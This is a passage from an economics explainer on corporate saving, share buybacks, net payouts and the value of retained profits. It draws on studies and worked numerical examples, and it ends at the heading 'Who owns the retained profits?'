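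The second cut, in the tax law of December 2017, was permanent. Companies had to pay a one-off tax on past foreign profits, at 15.5 per cent on the part they held as cash and 8 per cent on the rest, whether or not they brought the money home. Leaving it abroad no longer saved tax, so dividends from foreign subsidiaries surged in 2018. *U.S. Corporations' Repatriation of Offshore Profits* (2018), a study by Federal Reserve economists, looked at the 15 companies with the most cash abroad. Their buybacks rose from $23 billion in the last quarter of 2017 to $55 billion in the first quarter of 2018, but any effect on investment was harder to see.

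This supports the tax motive, because a company that needed the money as a reserve could have brought it home and kept it. The evidence isn't conclusive, though, because the same law cut the tax rate on American profits from 35 to 21 per cent, which left companies with more money to pay out in any case.

### Why are cash ratios falling?

Companies' cash ratios rose for decades and have now partly come down. The St. Louis Fed's *Financing R&D Spending* (2026) followed listed American companies outside finance and utilities from 1979 to 2024, giving larger companies more weight. The mean cash ratio rose by 9.1 percentage points between 1990 and 2010, then fell by 3.4 points between 2020 and 2024. The fall was largest among the companies with the most cash, at 14.9 points for the 90th percentile. Research spending rose by 2 per cent of assets on average between 2013 and 2024, and by 6.9 per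 cent at the 90th percentile. The St. Louis Fed economists think this fits the view that companies had saved the cash partly to pay for future innovation.

It does fit, but research had been rising for four decades, including the years when cash rose too. The starting point also matters, because companies built up unusually large reserves in 2020, during the pandemic. A FRED Blog post from the St. Louis Fed, which covers all nonfinancial corporations and counts only deposits, currency and money market funds, shows a much smaller decline. On that measure the ratio was about 2 per cent in 1990, passed 6 per cent during the pandemic and has recently been around 5.5 per cent.

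The fall is clearest among the companies building and supplying AI data centres. EconoTimes' *US tech firms lift investment to 22% of assets* (2026) summarises a St. Louis Fed study of ten of them, including Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia:

| Share of the ten companies' assets | 2018 or just before | 2022–2023 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | about 33% | 20% | 16% |
| Capital spending | 4–5% | 9% | nearly 13% |
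| Research | 7% | 11% | 9% |

Capital spending drove the latest rise in investment, while research has shrunk relative to assets since 2023. About 13 points of the 17-point fall in the cash ratio came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The St. Louis Fed economists date the AI era from 2018, so they can connect the whole decline to AI. But 2018 was also the first year in which these companies could bring foreign profits home without the old tax, and technology companies had been among the best placed to keep money abroad. The tax law probably explains a good part of the early decline. Other listed companies' cash ratio fell only from 14 to 11 per cent.

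A company's cash ratio can fall while its cash grows. If its cash rises from 33 to 48 while its assets rise from 100 to 300, the ratio falls from 33 to 16 per cent.

The data centre builders among the ten have been investing nearly all their operating cash flow. They added only about 2 per cent of it to their cash between late 2024 and mid-2026, according to EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026). The chipmakers invested little more than half of theirs, paid shareholders 34.4 per cent and repaid debt. Most of the income that the data centre builders retained therefore does not show up in their bank balances.

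### Managers who would rather keep the money

Managers may also hold on to cash because funding expansion from past profits makes them less dependent on shareholders. Jensen (1986), in *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, gave the best-known version of this argument. He defined free cash flow as the cash left after a company has funded every project that earns more than its cost of capital. The accounting measure used for the technology companies instead subtracts spending on both good and bad projects. Shareholders would be better off receiving Jensen's free cash flow, but paying it out shrinks the resources that managers control and forces them to ask investors, who can refuse, for more money when they next want to expand.

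Jensen thought debt could help, because a company can cut its dividend but cannot skip interest payments without risking bankruptcy. Takeovers could help too, since a buyer can replace the managers and pay out the cash.

A company that wins a large legal settlement has more money but no better projects than before, so on Jensen's reasoning it should pay most of the money out. Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1994), in *What Do Firms Do with Cash Windfalls?*, studied eleven such companies and concluded that their managers had mostly tried to keep the firm alive and independent, with themselves still in charge. The sample is too small to show how common this is.

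Share prices suggest that investors expect poorly governed companies to waste some of their cash. *Corporate Governance and the Value of Cash Holdings* (Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith, 2007) estimates that investors value a dollar held by such a company at only 42 to 88 cents, depending on the measure of governance.

The argument is weaker as an explanation of why cash rose. Bates and colleagues found no consistent evidence that conflicts between managers and owners contributed to the increase. Harford, Mansi and Maxwell (2008), in *Corporate Governance and Firm Cash Holdings in the US*, found that companies with weak shareholder rights held less cash, because their managers quickly spent it on acquisitions and equipment. Managers with little shareholder oversight may therefore expand the company more than they accumulate cash. When the tax on foreign profits fell, many managers paid cash out to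 shareholders, which also counts against the idea that they keep it whatever the circumstances.

Some human managers keep money that their firms' owners would prefer to receive, and they did so long before AI could run a firm. An AI-run firm that retained most of its profits would not stand out for that reason alone, whether it held them as cash or spent them on growth. Heavy retention also does not show that the owners object. Berkshire Hathaway paid a single dividend in the sixty years that Warren Buffett ran it, and in 2014 its shareholders voted overwhelmingly against a proposal for another. They could have voted for it or sold their shares. Cash ratios and saving rates do not measure whether owners have those choices.

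## How much cash do companies return to shareholders once buybacks are counted?

Berkshire Hathaway spent tens of billions of dollars buying back its own shares in Buffett's later years. This gave shareholders cash without lowering the company's saving as measured in the national accounts, which subtract dividends from saving but not buybacks. Companies can therefore have a high saving rate while handing most of their profit to shareholders.

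### Why a buyback leaves saving unchanged

The 100-unit company sector has 35 left after wages, taxes and interest. Suppose it passes 10 of this to shareholders, either as a dividend or by buying back shares:

| | Dividend of 10 | Buyback of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Left after wages, taxes and interest | 35 | 35 |
| Dividends | 10 | 0 |
| Saving | 25 | 35 |
| Investment | 23 | 23 |
| Net lending | 2 | 12 |
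| Spent on the companies' own shares | 0 | 10 |
| Added to cash | 2 | 2 |

In both cases shareholders receive 10 and the companies' bank balances grow by 2, but the saving rate is 25 per cent in one and 35 per cent in the other.

Household saving moves the opposite way. A dividend counts as income, but money from selling a share does not, because the seller has only swapped one asset for another. If households spend the 10 either way, their measured saving is 10 lower with the buyback. If companies simply switched from dividends to buybacks, corporate saving would rise and household saving would fall by the same amount, which is roughly what happened after 1980.

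Statisticians have a good reason not to count buybacks as distributed income. A company that sells new shares for 10 has not earned 10, so it would be odd to say that it distributes income when it buys them back. Chen and colleagues defend the rule with the case of a company that simultaneously issues and repurchases shares of equal value. The two transactions cancel out, and the company's saving does not change. If buybacks counted as distributions and share issues were not subtracted, the company would appear to have paid out money that its owners had just put in.

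The counterargument is that shareholders can end up in the same position whether a company pays a dividend or buys back shares. Suppose a company is worth 1,000, has 100 shares priced at 10 each, and wants to pay out 50. If it pays a dividend, each share receives 0.50 and then trades at 9.50. If it buys back five shares, the other 95 still trade at 10. A shareholder with 20 shares who sells one to the company finishes with 10 in cash and 190 in shares, the same as with the dividend.

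Governments often tax dividends and buybacks differently, and a buyback gives cash only to the shareholders who sell. If the company pays too much for its shares, those who sell gain at the expense of those who stay. Chen and colleagues conclude that adding buybacks to dividends would make sense only if the two were perfect substitutes. It is probably best to leave the measure of saving unchanged and look at net payout (dividends plus buybacks minus new share issues) alongside it.

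### The American switch to buybacks

Before 1982, American companies could buy their own shares, but those that did so on the open market risked being charged with manipulating the price. In November 1982 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, adopted Rule 10b-18, which gives a company a "safe harbour" from that charge if its purchases stay within limits on timing, price and daily volume.

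Grullon and Michaely (2002), in *Dividends, Share Repurchases, and the Substitution Hypothesis*, found that American companies' buybacks equalled 13 per cent of their dividends in 1980 and 113 per cent in 2000. They concluded that companies paid for many of these buybacks with money that would otherwise have gone into higher dividends.

The change also appears in FRED's *Nonfinancial Corporate Business; Equity and Investment Fund Shares; Liability, Transactions*, which goes back to 1946. Nonfinancial companies raised more from shareholders than they returned in most quarters until 1983, when they took in a net $25 billion. In 1984 they returned a net $66 billion, and the net flow stayed negative in almost every quarter until 1990. The timing exaggerates the rule's effect, though, because the series also subtracts the cash that companies pay to buy other companies, and takeovers surged in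 the mid-1980s.

Big American companies now spend much more on buybacks than on dividends. S&P 500 companies paid $665 billion in dividends and spent $1.02 trillion on buybacks in the year to September 2025, both records, according to S&P Global. Worldwide, dividends are still larger. Companies spent $1.46 trillion on buybacks in 2025, equal to 75 per cent of dividends, according to figures from the fund manager Capital Group reported in *Global share buybacks surge to $1.46trn in 2025* (Hawker 2026). Over the previous decade buybacks had grown by 123 per cent and dividends by 98 per cent, which implies that buybacks were about two-thirds of dividends at the start.

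Another fund manager, Janus Henderson, counted $572 billion of buybacks worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, up 26.8 per cent from a year earlier, according to Investment Week's *Global share buybacks jump 26.8% to $572bn as technology overtakes financials* (2026). That is far above Capital Group's quarterly average for 2025, so the two firms must be counting different companies, which makes their totals harder to compare. American companies paid $186.8 billion in dividends in the same quarter, according to Randall's *US dividend growth hits 8.7% in Q2 as AI cash flows surge* (2026).

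First Trust's *Factoid* (2026) gives $665 billion of S&P 500 buybacks for the first four months of the year. This figure almost certainly counts announced plans rather than completed purchases, because it implies about twice the rate at which companies had been buying. Companies often take years to complete a buyback plan and can drop it without much embarrassment, whereas investors punish a dividend cut.

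Technology companies overtook financial companies as the largest source of buybacks in the second quarter, even though Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had cut theirs sharply to pay for data centres. Much of the buying probably came from companies that profit from the data centre boom without paying for it, such as chipmakers.

### How much of the rise in saving was really buybacks?

Chen and colleagues tested whether the rise in corporate saving they found was mostly a switch to buybacks. For about 18,000 listed companies, they measured the long-run trends in the saving rate and in net buybacks (buybacks minus new shares) as a share of value added. They then checked whether companies whose saving rate rose faster had also increased their net buybacks more.

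A company whose saving rate rose by one percentage point more than another's typically raised its net buybacks by only 0.16 points more. For an extra one-point rise in net lending, the figure was 0.25 points. If the same proportions held for companies as a whole, buybacks would account for about 1.4 points of the 9-point rise in the saving rate and a little over 2 points of the similar rise in net lending. A larger part of the extra saving, about 45 cents of each dollar, went into cash.

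This is decent evidence that most of the extra saving stayed inside companies, but the test could understate the role of buybacks. It compares companies within the same country and industry, so it would miss a change they all made together, such as American companies taking up buybacks after 1982. The company accounts also start in 1989, when the first surge was nearly over, and end in 2013. Buybacks probably explain more of the extra saving in the United States, where net buybacks grew much faster than profits, than they do worldwide.

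Companies also changed how they used the money. In a later summary, Chen and colleagues reported that companies with growing net lending were more likely to stockpile cash from the early 2000s and less likely to buy back shares after the financial crisis.

### Subtracting new shares

Many buybacks only offset shares that companies give to their staff. Suppose a company pays an engineer 10 in new shares and then spends 10 on a buyback to keep the number of shares steady. The company has 10 less cash, the other shareholders own the same fraction as before, and the engineer has the money if she sells. In effect, the company has paid a wage. National accountants count the shares as wages, which lowers the company's saving by 10, and the share issue and the buyback cancel out in the financial accounts. But buyback totals still include the 10 as if it were a return to shareholders.

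Share-based pay also makes technology companies look better at generating cash. Operating cash flow excludes it because the company pays in shares rather than cash, and the cost appears later as a buyback.

S&P Global found that 312 companies in the S&P 500 had fewer shares outstanding in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, while 160 had more despite a record year of buybacks.

The table shows net share issuance by American nonfinancial corporations. The Federal Reserve's *Equity Issuance and Retirement* defines this as the money companies raise by selling shares minus what they spend retiring them through buybacks and cash takeovers. The 2021 and 2022 figures come from FRED's *Nonfinancial Corporate Business; Corporate Equities; Liability, Transactions*, and the rest from the Federal Reserve's June 2026 table.

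| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Q1 2026 (annual rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net share issuance, $ billion | −75 | −584 | −611 | −398 | −304 | +124 |

Nonfinancial corporations therefore returned a net $304 billion to shareholders through their shares in 2025, on top of dividends. Financial holding companies, which include the big banks, returned another $159 billion. The two amounts together are less than half of what S&P 500 companies alone spent on buybacks in the year to September. The comparison is rough because the Federal Reserve's figures also cover smaller and unlisted companies, but those companies are the most likely to be selling shares. A large part of the money that big companies return goes back into other companies.

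### Investors' money and AI firms

In early 2026, nonfinancial companies began to take in more from shareholders through share sales than they returned. The broader FRED series, which starts in 1946, shows inflows at an annual rate of $493 billion in the first quarter and $870 billion in the second, the highest on record in dollars. Inflows were larger relative to GDP in early 2000, at about 3.2 per cent, compared with 2.7 per cent in the second quarter of 2026.

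This series also includes equity other than shares, which the Federal Reserve put at an annual rate of $265 billion for the first quarter. If that amount stayed about the same in the second quarter, share sales exceeded buybacks and cash takeovers by an annual rate of about $600 billion, or $150 billion for the quarter.

AI companies have made some of the largest share sales since then. Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 was the largest ever, with a base offering of 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). In the first quarter of 2026, all American nonfinancial companies had raised only $25 billion more than they returned, according to FRED's *Nonfinancial Corporate Business; Corporate Equities; Liability (Excluding Ereits), Transactions*. The full $81 billion counts as new money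 for Anthropic only if it sold all the shares itself, because cash from any shares that early investors sold went to them.

Even companies that still pay shareholders have started raising money by selling shares. Alphabet's share sales in the third quarter of 2026 raised the equivalent of a quarter of what the five big data centre spenders had paid out in dividends and buybacks since January.

Selling shares does not change a company's saving, so the saving rate does not measure the cash that shareholders put in. If a company with zero saving raises 80 from shareholders and spends it on data centres, its investment is 80 and its net lending is −80. Households hold shares in return for their money, and whether they get it back depends on what the data centres earn and what the company does with the earnings.

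### Do buybacks starve investment?

The economist William Lazonick thinks American companies return too much. *Profits Without Prosperity* (2014) covers the 449 companies in the S&P 500 that were publicly listed from 2003 through 2012. They spent 54 per cent of their profits on buybacks and 37 per cent on dividends, which he argued left very little for new products or higher wages. He blamed the 1982 rule and paying executives in shares, which gives them a reason to push up the share price.

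Buybacks can help executives meet their targets by raising earnings per share. A company with profits of 100 and 100 shares earns 1.00 per share. If analysts expect 1.03, it can buy back four shares and report 1.04 without earning anything more. Almeida, Fos and Kronlund (2016), in *The Real Effects of Share Repurchases*, compared companies that, without a buyback, would have just missed analysts' forecasts with companies that would have just met them. The first group bought back more shares, and afterwards cut investment and jobs. This is the best evidence for Lazonick's side, because the two groups were otherwise very similar, but it applies only to companies with earnings close to forecasts.

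Between 2007 and 2016, S&P 500 companies paid out 96 per cent of their profits through dividends and buybacks. In *Short-Termism and Capital Flows* (2019), Jesse Fried and Charles Wang found a net payout of only 41 per cent after including all listed companies and subtracting the money companies raised by issuing shares. They also argued that shareholders put much of the cash into younger companies, which need it more.

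Another weakness of Lazonick's percentages is that they compare payouts with profit, which companies calculate after deducting wages, research and depreciation. A company that spends 60 on research and 40 on replacing worn-out machines, and then earns a profit of 100, can pay out 91 and still have invested 100. High payouts limit how fast such a company can expand with its own money, but they don't show that it has stopped investing.

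Fried and Wang's 41 per cent also has a weakness. Companies issue many of their new shares to staff or to the owners of businesses they acquire, and receive no cash for them. These shares save the company from paying in cash, so it is fair to subtract them from payouts, but less fair to describe them as money that shareholders put back in for investment.

When the data centre boom gave the five big spenders something to invest in, they cut their buybacks by more than four-fifths in a year, well before they touched their dividends. These companies seem to buy back shares with the money left over after investment, rather than investing what is left after buybacks. Companies with weaker prospects and executives under more pressure may behave differently.

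### Does business as a whole pay out more than it takes in?

The choice between dividends and buybacks stops mattering if lenders and shareholders are treated as one group of owners. What companies pay this group, after subtracting whatever it puts back in, is:

cash flow to owners = value added − wages − taxes − investment

In the 100-unit sector this is 100 − 57 − 8 − 23 = 12. It also equals interest plus dividends plus net lending, which is 0 + 10 + 2 if the sector pays the dividend and 0 + 0 + 12 if it buys back shares instead.

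*Assessing Dynamic Efficiency* (Abel, Mankiw and colleagues, 1989) uses a similar calculation to test whether a whole economy has built too much capital. Suppose an economy has capital of 300 and grows by 3 per cent a year. To keep capital in step with output, it has to add 9 a year beyond replacing what wears out. If the capital earns 5 per cent after wear, it brings in 15 and the owners can take out 6. If it earns only 2 per cent, it brings in 6 and the owners have to put in 3 every year, forever. Such an economy is "dynamically inefficient", meaning that it could build less and consume more both now and in every later year.

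Economists had often checked for this by comparing interest rates with growth. That is unreliable, because the interest rate on safe government bonds can stay below the growth rate while risky business capital earns far more. Abel and colleagues compared cash flows instead. Let D be all income from capital minus all investment, and V the market value of the capital:

- if D/V stays above some fixed positive number in every year, the economy is efficient;
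- if D/V stays below some fixed negative number in every year, it is inefficient.

If D is positive in some years and negative in others, the test is inconclusive. D should include taxes on profit here, because the test is about what capital contributes, whoever receives it. Including them raises D from 12 to 17 in the 100-unit sector.

Abel and colleagues found that capital income exceeded investment in the United States in every year from 1929 to 1985. They also found that capital income exceeded investment in six other rich economies.

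Geerolf (2018), in *Reassessing Dynamic Efficiency*, repeated the exercise with newer data and got a very different answer. No advanced economy clearly passed, and Japan and South Korea clearly failed, meaning they had built too much capital. Two corrections to capital income matter most. Part of what a self-employed plumber earns is pay for her work rather than a return on her van, so it should not count as capital income. Rent on land should not count either, because nobody had to invest to create the land. If an economy's capital income is 30 and its investment is 22, it seems to pass by 8. Subtracting 5 for the work of the self-employed and 5 for land rent leaves capital income of 20, so the economy fails by 2.

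A country that does not pass the test has not necessarily built too much capital, so for the other countries Geerolf's result mostly reopens the question. The test also depends on the future, since "every year" includes years that have not happened yet. Barbie, Hagedorn and Kaul had already objected in *Assessing Aggregate Tests of Efficiency for Dynamic Economies* that Abel and colleagues made strong hidden assumptions about those future years. Using their own test, they still found that the United States did not build too much capital. Their work came before Geerolf's corrections, so it does not settle whether the US would pass with his data.

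Cash flow to owners looks stronger when only American corporations are counted. In *Reconciling Macroeconomics and Finance for the U.S. Corporate Sector*, Atkeson, Heathcote and Perri calculate it as value added minus taxes, wages and investment. They find that it has been a larger share of value added since about 2000 than in the preceding decades, and they use this to explain much of the rise in the value of American companies. Their finding is consistent with Geerolf's, which covers whole economies. His correction for self-employment does not affect corporations, which have no self-employed owners, but his correction for land does.

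Published data allow a rough estimate of American nonfinancial corporations' net payments to their owners in 2025. Their net lending was between −$99 billion and +$263 billion, depending on the account. Adding the S&P 500's $665 billion of dividends, as a stand-in for the sector's, gives between $566 billion and $928 billion, or about 4 to 6 per cent of value added. The stand-in includes banks' dividends and leaves out those of smaller companies. The estimate also leaves out interest, which would raise it because these companies have $9.3 trillion more debt than interest-earning assets. None of these problems looks large enough to make the total negative, so American companies as a whole were still paying their owners more than they took from them, though some of the money came from subsidiaries abroad.

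Companies that earn high profits because they face little competition can have total income above their investment even when an extra machine earns almost nothing, so a positive figure does not prove that the latest investment was worthwhile. The size of those profits is disputed, and estimates of markups vary widely.

The total can be positive even when some large companies spend more cash than they bring in. The five big data centre spenders together had negative free cash flow over the first nine months of 2026, so they were relying on lenders, shareholders and their own reserves. One year of negative free cash flow is normal for a company that is building quickly, but it would become a problem for the owners if the spending never produced enough cash to make the flow positive again.

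## Do retained profits make shareholders richer?

Cash flow to owners shows what companies pay their investors in a single year. The value of a company's shares depends on what shareholders expect to receive in all later years. Money that comes later is worth less today, because the shareholder could have invested it elsewhere in the meantime:

value of shares = payout in year 1 / (1 + r) + payout in year 2 / (1 + r)² + payout in year 3 / (1 + r)³ + …

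Here r is the discount rate, the yearly return shareholders could earn on a similar investment. The payouts include buybacks and are net of any money shareholders put in.

Profits affect the value of shares only through the payouts they make possible. Some economists discount profits instead, as Poterba (1987) does in *Tax Policy and Corporate Saving*. The two methods agree if new investments earn exactly the discount rate, r, and the investor counts only profits from capital the company already has. An investor who counts both a retained profit and the dividends it later produces counts the same money twice.

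### What is a retained dollar worth?

Suppose a company could pay out a dollar but invests it at 5 per cent a year instead, and the discount rate is also 5 per cent. After 30 years the dollar has grown to $4.32. If the company then pays it out, the payment is worth 4.32/1.05³⁰, or one dollar, today. The shareholder loses nothing by waiting, whether for 10 years or 100.

A retained dollar adds nothing to the value of a company's shares if the company never pays the money out, however many factories it builds. A shareholder could still sell her shares, but the buyer would receive no payouts either. He would pay for them only if he expected to resell them, which is a bubble. In practice, shareholders can usually vote for a payout or sell the whole company to somebody who will break it up, so retained dollars are rarely completely worthless.

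Shareholders can also lose their claim while they wait. A government may seize the company, or the people who control it may sell themselves cheap shares or move its assets into another business. If the chance of this is 2 per cent each year, the claim has a 0.98³⁰, or about 55 per cent, chance of lasting 30 years, so the retained dollar is worth about 55 cents today.

The table compares this with a company whose shareholders face no such risk but whose managers earn only 3 per cent on retained profits.

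| Years until the company pays out | Earns 5%, no risk | Earns 5%, 2% yearly risk of losing the claim | Earns 3%, no risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1.00 | $0.82 | $0.83 |
| 30 | $1.00 | $0.55 | $0.56 |
| 100 | $1.00 | $0.13 | $0.15 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Insecure ownership and poor investment reduce the value of retained profits by almost the same amount. We therefore cannot tell from a low share price whether investors expect to lose their claim or expect managers to waste the money.

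A retained dollar can also be worth more than a dollar. If the company earns 7 per cent a year on it for ten years, and shareholders could earn 5 per cent elsewhere, it is worth $1.21 today. This can happen when outside investors cannot judge a project and demand too high a return, so the company can fund it only from its own profits. Poterba thought some companies were in this position and others had managers who invested badly, but he could not tell which was more common.

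### Tobin's q as a test

Tobin's q is the market value of a company divided by the replacement cost of its assets. Suppose a company has no debt, and its assets earn 5 a year and would cost 100 to replace. If it pays out half its profit and reinvests the rest at 5 per cent, its payouts start at 2.5 and grow by 2.5 per cent a year. At a discount rate of 5 per cent the shares are worth 2.5/(0.05 − 0.025) = 100, so q is 1. Any other split gives the same q, as long as the company pays out something.

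If shareholders have a probability h each year of losing everything, the split starts to matter:

q = payout share × r × (1 − h) / [(1 + r) − (1 + g)(1 − h)]

where g, the growth rate, is the reinvested share of profit times r.

| Share of profit reinvested | q with no risk | q with a 0.5% yearly risk | q with a 2% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Half | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
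| 80% | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| All, for ever | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If shareholders doubt that they will keep their claim on retained profits, q should fall as companies retain more. Such doubt may be one reason for Japan's low share valuations. A test has to compare companies that retain different amounts, or countries that protect shareholders differently, because a single company's q can be high for other reasons. A company with little competition, or with valuable patents that statisticians miss, might have a q of 3, and its q would still be 2 if investors marked it down by a third for weak shareholder rights.

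Comparing companies is also difficult because those with the best projects tend to retain more and to have a high q. When Poterba added q for American companies as a whole to his equations for dividends, he found signs that companies paid out slightly less in the long run when q was high. The estimates were too imprecise to rely on, but their direction is consistent with companies retaining profits because they have good uses for them.

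Cash gives a cleaner test than factories, since a dollar of cash costs a dollar to replace. Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith estimated that investors valued a dollar of cash at 42 to 88 cents in a poorly governed company and at roughly twice as much in a well-governed one. If the only reason for the discount were a 2 per cent risk each year of losing the claim, a value of 88 cents would mean investors expected to wait about six years for the money, and 42 cents would mean 43 years. Few investors can have expected to wait that long, so they probably feared that managers would waste the money. This fits Harford and colleagues' finding that managers with little shareholder oversight spend cash quickly.

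The evidence on retained profits in general is older and more mixed. Poterba mentions studies finding that companies earned less on projects financed from retained profits than on those financed by borrowing or issuing shares, though he considers this evidence hard to evaluate. He also cites work by Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen suggesting that small companies may earn very high returns on the extra profits they retain. A retained dollar is therefore probably worth less at a mature company with few good projects than at a small one that is short of money.

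### Did share values keep up with retained profits?

National figures allow a rougher check. *The Anatomy of the Global Saving Glut* (Bauluz, Novokmet and Schularick, 2022) splits the growth of household wealth in the United States, China, France, Germany, Spain and Britain into new saving and rising asset prices. It counts retained profits as saving by the households that own the companies, and only the rest of the rise in share values as a capital gain.

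If each retained dollar had added exactly a dollar to share values, and nothing else had moved them, no capital gain would be left over. The table shows retained profits and the leftover capital gain as percentages of the growth in household wealth. The last column divides their sum by retained profits.

| | Retained profits | Capital gains on shares and businesses | Rise in value per dollar retained |
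|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1980–2018 | 24 | 27 | $2.1 |
| Europe, 1980–2018 | 18 | 1 | $1.1 |
| China, 1995–2018 | 11 | 16 | $2.5 |

Investors clearly did not treat retained profits as worthless in any of the three. But this is weak evidence about the value of a single retained dollar, because share prices also rise when interest rates fall or when people expect higher profits. The capital gains also include gains on unincorporated businesses. Bauluz and colleagues attribute more than half of the rise in share prices to retained profits, but they assume that each retained dollar adds a dollar to share values, so their estimate is not evidence for that assumption.

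### Do shareholders see through the corporate veil?

A company that retains more profit may make its shareholders richer without changing how much they spend. Suppose a shareholder receives 10 less in dividends and her shares rise in value by 10. If she regards the company's saving as her own, she can save 10 less herself, by selling some shares or putting less in the bank, and spend as much as before. Total private saving (by households and companies together) does not change. If she ignores the company's saving, she spends less and private saving rises. Economists say that such a shareholder fails to pierce the corporate veil.

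In 1958 Edward Denison noticed that American private saving was steadier than either household or corporate saving, as if changes in one offset changes in the other. But a simple comparison of the two can mislead, because a boom that makes companies more productive may raise both at once.

To separate the effect of corporate saving from other influences on household saving, Poterba studied changes in corporate saving caused by taxes. When dividends become less heavily taxed relative to capital gains, companies pay out more and save less. He assumed that this tax difference affected household saving only through companies' decisions. If shareholders fully count corporate saving as their own, a dollar less of it should leave private saving unchanged, because households would save a dollar more. If they ignore corporate saving, private saving should fall by a dollar.

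| Period | Fall in private saving for each dollar less of corporate saving |
|---|---|
| 1948–1986 | 23 to 33 cents |
| 1931–1986, without the war years | 65 to 84 cents |

Poterba estimated that households offset half to three-quarters of any change in corporate saving, so a one-dollar fall in corporate saving reduces private saving by 25 to 50 cents. He used this to calculate that the American tax reform of 1986, which raised taxes on companies and cut them for individuals, could reduce private saving by $10 billion to $20 billion a year.

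The estimates for 1948–1986 have standard errors of about 20 cents, so they are consistent with no veil. Robert Hall, the paper's discussant, pointed out that only the data from the Depression gave a conclusive result. He also objected that Poterba counted dividends but not buybacks.

Auerbach and Hassett (1991), in *Corporate Savings and Shareholder Consumption*, pointed out that a lower tax on dividends makes shareholders richer, so they may spend more even if they see through the veil perfectly. They proposed a stricter definition, under which a veil exists only if moving part of a person's wealth into or out of companies, while keeping her total wealth the same, changes how much she spends.

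Auerbach and Hassett's dividend test used the idea that a shareholder who knows a dividend is coming already counts it as wealth, so her spending should not jump when it arrives. In American data from the late 1940s to the mid-1980s, spending responded strongly to predictable changes in wages, as if nearly half of all wages went to people who spent them as they came in. They found no clear response to predictable changes in dividends, which suggests that no corporate veil kept shareholders from counting future dividends as wealth.

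This is weak evidence, as they acknowledged. Dividends are such a small part of income that, even if people spent them exactly like wages, the effect on total spending would be about as small as the measured one.

Auerbach and Hassett also found that an extra dollar of wealth outside companies, such as houses and bank deposits, was associated with about 7 cents more spending, while an extra dollar of company shares was associated with almost none. That could mean that shareholders ignore gains on their shares, or that they are rich and spend little of any extra dollar. In a 1983 survey, the 5 per cent of people with the highest incomes owned 78 per cent of company shares but only 41 per cent of other wealth.

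Poterba returned to the question in 1991 in *Dividends, Capital Gains, and the Corporate Veil*, using data for Britain, Canada and the United States. He again described his results as inconclusive, though they suggested a corporate veil in all three countries. National totals change slowly and combine shareholders with everyone else, so more data of the same kind was unlikely to settle the question.

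### What households do with dividends and capital gains

When Microsoft paid a $32 billion dividend in December 2004, the largest payout any company had ever made, standard theory predicted that its shareholders would hardly change their spending. They had more cash, but their shares were worth correspondingly less, so they were no richer. *The Effect of Dividends on Consumption* (Baker, Nagel and Wurgler, 2007) tested this prediction with data on individual households.

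Baker, Nagel and Wurgler (2007) used an American survey from 1988 to 2001 to compare households with similar incomes, wealth and total returns on their shares, but different amounts of dividends. An extra dollar of dividends went with 16 cents more spending on everyday items such as food, clothes and transport, and about 75 cents more spending overall. The total return made no detectable difference to spending. The comparison comes close to Auerbach and Hassett's definition of a veil, because only the form of the return differs.

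People who plan to spend a lot may choose shares that pay dividends, so the dividends may not cause the spending. Baker and colleagues therefore compared changes in spending and dividends within the same household, and found that spending rose by the equivalent of about 22 to 37 cents for each extra dollar of annual dividends. That is well below 75 cents, but the survey measured spending and dividends over different periods, which pushes the estimate down. The survey data are also noisy, and more than half the households reported no dividends.

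Records of tens of thousands of accounts at a discount broker from 1991 to 1996 showed a similar pattern. On average, investors withdrew modest ordinary dividends in full, but only part of very large dividends and of special dividends, which are one-off payments. Because investors cannot plan for special dividends, the withdrawals that followed them suggest that the payment itself affected what people did. Baker and colleagues attribute this mainly to mental accounting, the habit of treating dividends as income to spend and share gains as savings to leave alone.

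Sweden has better data because it taxed wealth until 2007 and its tax authority therefore recorded every share and fund that each household owned outside pensions. *Stock Market Returns and Consumption* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Majlesi, 2020) uses these records for 1999 to 2007 and calculates spending as the part of income that households did not save. Because households might sell shares to pay for a new car, the paper bases its estimates on the gains and dividends each household would have received if it had kept its earlier shares.

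| Swedish households, by financial wealth | Spent from each extra krona of unrealised share gains | Spent from each extra krona of dividends |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | 23% | 40–60% |
| Top 30% | about 3% | 40–60% |

The bottom half owned less than 7 per cent of all shares, so the 3 per cent figure matters most for total spending. Suppose a company with rich shareholders retains 10 that it used to pay out, and the total value of its shares rises by 10. By these estimates, its shareholders spend 4 to 6 less because of the lost dividend and only 0.3 more because of the gain.

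Di Maggio and colleagues therefore support a partial veil, since people do spend something from gains they have not cashed in. They attribute it to households planning their spending from dividends and from gains separately, as if the two were unrelated sources of income.

Shareholders who leave a gain unspent still own it. If they spent 3 per cent of it a year, they would take decades to use it up. In the meantime they have a larger reserve for emergencies or to leave to their children. Low spending from share gains shows that retained profits reach consumption slowly, but it doesn't prove that the owners gained nothing.

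### Did household saving make up for corporate saving?

If shareholders partly treat company saving as their own, households should save less when companies save more. Chen and colleagues report that this happened worldwide. But Dao and Maggi found no such offset in household net lending in countries where companies had become net lenders, and concluded that households there had not treated company saving as their own.

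The findings are compatible because saving and net lending are different. Suppose households save 8 and spend 6 on new housing, so their net lending is 2. If their saving falls to 5 and their spending on housing falls to 3, their net lending is still 2. The studies also cover different countries and periods, since Dao and Maggi looked only at rich countries and their data start in 1995.

Neither result is good evidence about what shareholders do. Suppose companies cut wages by 5 and keep the money, while their workers go on spending as before. Household saving falls by 5 and corporate saving rises by 5, just as if shareholders had saved less because their companies saved more, but shareholders have not changed their behavior. To distinguish the two cases, researchers need to know which households saved less.

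### Who owns the retained profits?

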